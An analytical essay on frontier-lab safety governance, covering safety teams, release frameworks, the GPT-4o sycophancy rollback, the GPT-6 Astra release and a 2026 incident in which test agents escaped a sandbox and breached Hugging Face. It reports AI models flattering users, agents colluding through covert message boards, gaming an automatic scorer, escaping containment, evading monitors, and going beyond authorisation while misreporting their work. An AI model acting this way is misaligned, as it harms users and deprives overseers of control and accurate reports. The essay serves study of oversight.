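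Safety teams may have more influence than ethics teams did. They include admired scientists, and some of their research improves products, because customers want models that follow instructions. But like ethics teams, they have to work to launch dates in companies that reorganise.

### Two teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes the promise more broadly, as 20 per cent of the company's computing power for safety research. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 per cent of the total after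 four years.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures showing how much the team received.

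OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team included a number, which made it easier to check than a general commitment to safety and gave reporters something to ask about. But only OpenAI could measure whether it was keeping the promise, and the team couldn't force it to. A team doesn't really have a budget if managers can refuse each request. Because Superalignment was a research team, we can learn more from its history about control over money and computers than about who at OpenAI could block a launch.

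The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 is weaker evidence about the power of safety teams than it first seemed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given its head, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. According to Platformer, whose columnist has a partner at Anthropic, OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that human-level AI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, likewise described a team that was meant to communicate the mission to employees and the public. Some accounts seem to be mistaken in describing it as a technical group that made sure AI systems followed human intentions.

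OpenAI may have lost some useful internal critics by breaking up this group, but the closure doesn't show that the company cut technical safety research. It fits the pattern of reorganisation that Ali and colleagues found. Both teams lasted less than a year and a half, which is little time to build the trust that staff without formal authority depend on.

### 373 people

The Bloomberg columnist also asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures on their staff. When they declined, the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 per cent.

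Glass.ai looked for anyone who might fit, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for finding faults. It also counted people working on security and on the harm chatbots do to users' mental health, so the number working on catastrophic risk could be well below 373. But a search of public pages will miss people who don't describe their work online.

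OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but wouldn't provide their own. Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff at the four companies, the true share would still be below 7 per cent. The companies could easily improve the estimate by publishing a count and explaining whom they included.

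Even an exact count of safety staff would be a poor measure of their power. One person who can halt a launch has more power over it than a hundred who write reports. If a laboratory hires a thousand salespeople, the percentage of its staff who work on safety falls, so it will appear to care less about safety even if its safety team hasn't changed.

### Separate or spread out?

Anthropic also told the columnist that it embeds safety across all its key teams. This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it makes the company harder to judge from outside, since OpenAI could have said something similar when it handed Superalignment's work to other groups.

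A separate safety team can have its own head and budget, so a product manager can't simply tell it to stop. Safety staff who work inside product teams hear about problems sooner, but their pay and promotion may depend on the people whose launches they would delay. Spreading the work across product teams also makes it easier for each person to assume somebody else has checked. One of Rakova's interviewees said that raising a new concern led to the question "Whose job is this?" Another, a data scientist who volunteered with the responsible AI team, saw ethical problems but had to leave the decisions to more senior people.

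No study seems to have compared frontier laboratories that organise safety in these different ways. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), an experiment on software, offers a limited analogy. It compares single AI agents with teams of agents, including on a task that involved detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to fix a harm they had discovered. Designating one agent as safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases detected by 26 percentage points, mostly because the team then did more to test for harm, discover it and fix it. Giving the team a safety document raised the share by 15 points, but made no clear difference to how often the agents tested for harm or discovered it.

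AI agents don't have promotions to lose, so the experiment leaves out much of what stopped ethics staff from speaking up. For the same reason, it suggests that members of a group can fail to take responsibility even when nobody is afraid. This is some support for giving that responsibility to a named person, though people may not behave as these agents did.

NASA found after Challenger that a central safety office isn't enough if safety staff still depend on the projects they check. It might be better to put safety staff in product teams from the start but have them report to someone whose pay and budget don't depend on the launch.

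A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies that had moved in this direction. Product teams there had to assess a product's likely impact at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment classed as sensitive. These interviewees usually liked the system, and many others cited similar formal checks for privacy and security as an example to follow. We can conclude only that the system made the work easier, because Ali and colleagues didn't measure whether the committees stopped a larger number of harmful products.

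## How do companies decide to release a model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At each company, staff test the model and report to more senior people, who decide. The companies give their safety reviewers different amounts of power to stop a launch. Recent decisions at OpenAI give some idea of how much the written rules matter.

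### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold when it could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical model.

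OpenAI staff set warning levels for automated tests, then run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, how well each works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

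But the group has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They can decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. They also appoint the group's members and chair, and control the resources for safeguards. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, but only the full board can reverse it.

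OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI would find it hard to justify a precise figure for a disaster that has never happened, but without one, outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its own rule. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

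### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic replaced those versions with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains why it is continuing to develop and release its models.

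Some of these reports need approval from Anthropic's board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, approval is required when the decision rests partly on marginal risk, for example if Anthropic argues that its model adds little danger because rivals already sell similar ones. In other cases management can apparently go ahead without either body. An outside reviewer has to examine a heavily redacted report, but only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI describes as a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers.

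At Google DeepMind, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) allows general release only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approves the safety case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company extended these reviews later that year to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels. According to Google (2026), the body that approves model releases is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum.

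Formally, this forum has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a release needs its approval. Its actual power depends on who sits on it and whether a senior Google executive can overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework's April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

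### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for what its models could do, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI points out that Anthropic can now signal in a Risk Report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

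There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the danger may barely fall, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. A promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept would also have misled the public. But the old promise was valuable because keeping it might require sacrifices. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

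The change resembles normalisation of deviance in that it altered a safety standard, but Anthropic made it openly and gave its reasons. It also shows how little a voluntary framework can restrain the company that writes it. OpenAI's leaders likewise make the final decision on changes to their company's framework, so it has the same weakness.

Such promises now have some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which in places goes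 beyond what the law requires. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

### A test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without first asking the joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board that was supposed to approve such releases. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that its Bing search engine had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved this only afterwards.

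Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missed approval from an employee, who stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting. The executives at the meeting hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI has since written its Preparedness Framework, so the same thing might not happen today. But a committee can review only the models that somebody brings to it. In this case, the public learned of the missed approval about a year and a half later, from a former employee.

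### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

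The fault came from the last stage of training, in which reward signals score the model's answers and the training adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

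The test results before launch were mostly good. The model did well on standard sets of questions, including those about its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and some researchers there were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

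OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well.

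By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers. Like NASA's engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers suspected a problem but had no numbers to support their suspicion.

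The decision to launch was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about eight in ten faulty updates and about three in ten sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would have about a 23 per cent chance of being faulty, up from 10 per cent, so it would probably be fine. But delaying a routine update by two weeks does little harm, and a 23 per cent chance of harming people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice seems a good reason to wait.

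Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The Preparedness Framework played no visible part in the decision, although OpenAI had published a new version of it only ten days earlier. None of its three categories covers flattery or emotional influence, and OpenAI had moved persuasion risks out of the framework in the same revision. The company handled the update as an ordinary product launch.

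### Releasing a Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was a much harder test of the framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold.

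OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet its stricter security controls. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It doesn't seem to have published a revised framework first.

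A critic could call this a breach, since OpenAI kept developing a model it suspected was Critical. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it only had a suspicion, and that the rule lets development continue once the company has specified its safeguards, which it did that month. The rule's wording supports either view. It doesn't specify where OpenAI must set out the new standards or require anyone outside the company to agree that they are adequate.

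The Critical rating seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra. The company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to demonstrate that an attack works. A small group of testers got the full abilities first. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI might have taken many of the same steps after the Hugging Face attack even without a framework, and outsiders cannot separate the two causes.

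OpenAI's tests gave it some reason for confidence. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models a chance to attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

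However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written-out reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of its three main safeguards, along with alignment and security. Somebody therefore had to judge that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, and the framework has no formula for weighing one against the other.

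On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note about those results to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's testing. OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model went beyond what the user had authorised or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse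 than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't identify.

The fault came partly from an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up on fewer tasks. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits that people set on purpose.

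None of these reports identifies the rule that stopped the launch. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for how honestly a model reports its work, though dishonest reporting could undermine the case that a Critical model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may instead have applied the rule that deception can block a launch, which it committed to nearly 17 months earlier, after the episode in which GPT-4o flattered users.

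OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product, and the company was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a recent flagship. Refusing to release GPT-6 Astra would have cost far more and been better evidence that safety tests can stop a launch. Still, OpenAI gave up a new product the day before its annual developer conference, which must have been inconvenient.

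OpenAI launched GPT-4o when its measurements were good but testers had doubts, and did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra when its measurements were bad. We still don't know whether the company would keep its promise to block a launch based on testers' impressions alone.

### Does the person who decides understand the decision?

A chief executive can follow every step of a safety framework and still approve a model without understanding the argument that it is safe. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and AI systems can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

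They propose that the person who decides should write a Personal Understanding Statement. It would cover the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. For each, the decision-maker would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Before releasing Astra, for instance, an executive might have had to predict what kinds of sabotage the monitors would miss and say what test result would have changed their mind.

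Under the proposal, a feeling of unease also counts as a clue that the safety argument has a hidden flaw. This rule would have given the GPT-4o testers' impressions a formal place in the decision, though it wouldn't have settled how much weight they deserved.

Nobody has shown that the method works in a real company. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't given them to anyone. An executive could also ask an assistant or an AI model to draft the statement, so the statement would be worth little without live questioning.

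### What the record leaves out

In the GPT-4o post-mortem and *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision, without naming anyone or saying whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI probably has some of this information in writing, because the framework commits it to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and an official inquiry could demand the files. An interviewer could question several members of the group separately and compare their accounts, which would also bring out objections that nobody wrote down.

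The public accounts of these launches omit the deadlines people were working to. Analysts can compare release dates with the dates of conferences and rivals' launches, but dates that coincide don't show that anyone felt hurried. Internal schedules and messages would be much better evidence, but outsiders usually see those only through a court case, an inquiry or a leak.

Rejected options are harder to learn about afterwards. The Safety Advisory Group might have considered a longer delay for Astra, or a release without access to outside tools, and dropped the idea after ten minutes. People forget such options quickly and, like Spencer, remember the rest as tidier than it was. An observer in the room could record the options as people raised them. Earlier drafts of the safeguards report would be the next best source.

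The biggest gap may be what companies do with a model before they release it. Staff can give an unreleased model access to the company's own code and computers, where a failure could do more damage than in a customer's chat window. OpenAI's system card describes alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, and a restricted period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Its section on internal use doesn't give the length of that period or the number of people involved. An auditor who could inspect the access logs would find both. An anonymous staff survey could reveal what people used the model for and whether they worked around the restrictions.

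To learn how the process usually works, researchers would need more than a full account of one launch. They would need a list of every model the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed, including the uneventful cases, with the group's recommendation and the final decision on each. The most useful figure would be how often the chief executive released a model against the group's advice. OpenAI could publish that number without revealing anything about how its models work.

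## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the laboratories?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. To judge OpenAI as an organisation, we need to know what its staff noticed beforehand and what they did about it, more than how the agents did it.

Two documents cover this in unusual detail. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested (Fortune, 2026).

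### Six weeks of warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI reconstructs what people saw and when. Its agents got their software from an internal store that many of them shared. In May they began using it to leave each other messages, which nobody had intended. A test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, led to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
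| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its maker; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
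| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had collected | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack |

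The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the first warning came more than six weeks before it.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders had already found both the messages and the misuse of the network. OpenAI's account doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought signs of hacking were normal in a hacking test. They also didn't know what would happen next. But they could have stopped the run and restarted it the next day, which is much easier than postponing a launch.

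The warnings also failed to reach the right people. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, and responders had seen it again in June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. This looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, which can keep information from people without anyone hiding it.

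Those leaders seem to have treated the July crash as an ordinary security fault. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store went into service.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a different attack. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. The company says these agents played no part in the break-in. Staff following up the alert found the stolen passwords and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have connected OpenAI to the break-in anyway.

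OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it told Hugging Face and five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The company disclosed quickly once it knew, but it took eight days from the start of the attack to notice anything wrong.

OpenAI corrected its public account more than once over the following weeks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends this because dated corrections preserve a record of what a company knew and when. One addition it lists is that Astra, then unreleased, wasn't involved. The technical report adds that some of the agents that took control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a different model from the same family as Astra. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first might have worried less about Astra.

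### What OpenAI stopped, and what it changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. But on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from that family, which suggests that even in an emergency OpenAI had no complete list of where its most dangerous models were running.

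Most of the changes OpenAI then announced were technical. It cut research systems off from the internet, put risky code inside stronger barriers, and extended automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI said this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

That claim may well be right, but better monitoring helps only with the warnings that people miss. In this case, a human team had an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warnings and failing to act on them.

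A new rule about alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June the test went on unless somebody decided that it had to stop. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA expected its engineers to prove that there was a danger. The rule will be hard to keep if most alerts turn out to be false, because staff will get used to dismissing them.

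OpenAI also plans to settle who may pause or end a test, isolate a system, warn outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that responsibility was unclear in July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security firm's advisers still saw open questions about what controls and governance the industry should adopt.

### Seven questions

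Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, in order;
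- how their reasoning developed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident, and how good its planned remedies were.

None of the seven questions was about staffing, deadlines or management. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how the company had put the data together. The period OpenAI set for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, includes the day on-call staff let the test continue. But nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and it wasn't their job to ask who had made that decision. By contrast, the Columbia inquiry examined budgets, schedules and the chain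 of command as causes of the accident.

METR has called for broader investigations than this one. According to The Decoder, investigators would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies dealt with the cause, which could take weeks or months. Such investigations would explain much more about why the agents behaved as they did, but still little about why people let the test continue.

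OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published analysis, apart from the general terms of the work. METR says the text points out every removal that was important to the conclusions, such as some background on how the main model was trained. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to review the records. It acknowledges that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced its wording and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

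The investigation was still more than a formality. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a far more complete set.

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

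OpenAI's report also focuses on technical lessons. The company says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests, and it accepts that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". An account of the June decision would belong in that review.

### Shared tests and shared contractors

Some of the problems originated outside OpenAI. ExploitGym's creators think that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires, so an agent can succeed on those tasks only by cheating. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898, or 22 per cent, that no model had ever solved. But these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

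Any company that runs ExploitGym unchanged gives its agents the same impossible tasks. Artifactory, which OpenAI uses to store software, is also an outside product, and the agents found flaws in it that its maker hadn't known about. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

Companies may share contractors as well. Dubach notes that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Britain's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular tests models for several AI developers. If a contractor like this uses the same faulty test set-up for three clients, all three may have an incident within weeks. An analyst could easily conclude that three companies had been careless, even though the contractor's mistake caused all three incidents.

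The clients would still be partly responsible, because they chose the contractor and could have checked its work. Similarly, a contractor built the space shuttle's booster joints, but NASA's managers read the damage reports and approved the flights. To divide the responsibility fairly, researchers would need the contracts, which should specify who controls a test's internet connection, who watches the test while it runs, and whom the contractor must tell if an agent gets out. They would also need to know whether the contractor warned its other clients after the first incident.

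### "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken"

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic in autumn 2026, after resigning from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and isn't as careful as he thinks it needs to be.

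Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him attributing this to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thinks that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence find it hard to be humble about a new danger. He wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries. He also wants new science that can show whether models will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

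He didn't think new rules would be enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him saying that laboratories should be run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backups and slow planning that an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He felt he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

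OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The company did stop training the models involved in the attack, though only after its agents had broken into another company, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, which is some evidence against Robinson's picture of a company that fixes things only after release.

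Robinson's experience makes him a good witness on how OpenAI prepares its launches. He may know less about the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But he describes a habit of fixing problems as they arise, and that fits the events of early July. Staff discovered that an intruder had taken control of an important system, and they repaired it and restarted the tests two days later.

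### Culture, speed or ordinary error?

Ordinary engineering error explains a good deal of this. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, the tests contained impossible tasks by mistake, and OpenAI had given many agents the same password. Some of it also fits Perrow's view that unplanned interactions are inevitable in complex systems. For example, agents used a store for distributing software to conspire. Events then moved very fast, and within 13 hours of first running their own code on a Hugging Face machine, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers.

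But error mostly explains how the agents got out. It doesn't explain why people who knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the network let them continue. Responders had already found the misuse by then, so stopping it didn't require anyone to foresee an unlikely combination of faults.

Culture could explain that decision if staff had got used to agents cheating. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that affects all leading models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. People who deal with a problem every week may well stop seeing it as dangerous, as NASA's engineers did with eroded O-rings. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The researchers may have known this at the time, which would mean that some people at the company had lived with the behaviour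 for weeks, or they may have learned it during the investigation.

Complaints about OpenAI's priorities also long predate the attack, so they aren't just hindsight. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Jan Leike's complaint about safety culture when he left. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei. According to Tech Brew's summary, it alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeatedly neglected safety commitments he had promoted in public. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, which is a reason for caution about his notes. Even if all these complaints are accurate, they concern leaders' priorities and don't show that those priorities affected an on-call engineer's decision on a Saturday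 in June.

There is less direct evidence that competitive speed contributed to the incidents, partly because nobody had the job of looking for it. The main model wasn't meant for release, so no launch date obviously depended on testing it, although the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Competition could have contributed indirectly, by drawing engineers towards products and away from research security. OpenAI had mostly monitored its models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, and much less during research testing. That might reflect competitive pressure, or a reasonable guess about where the danger was.

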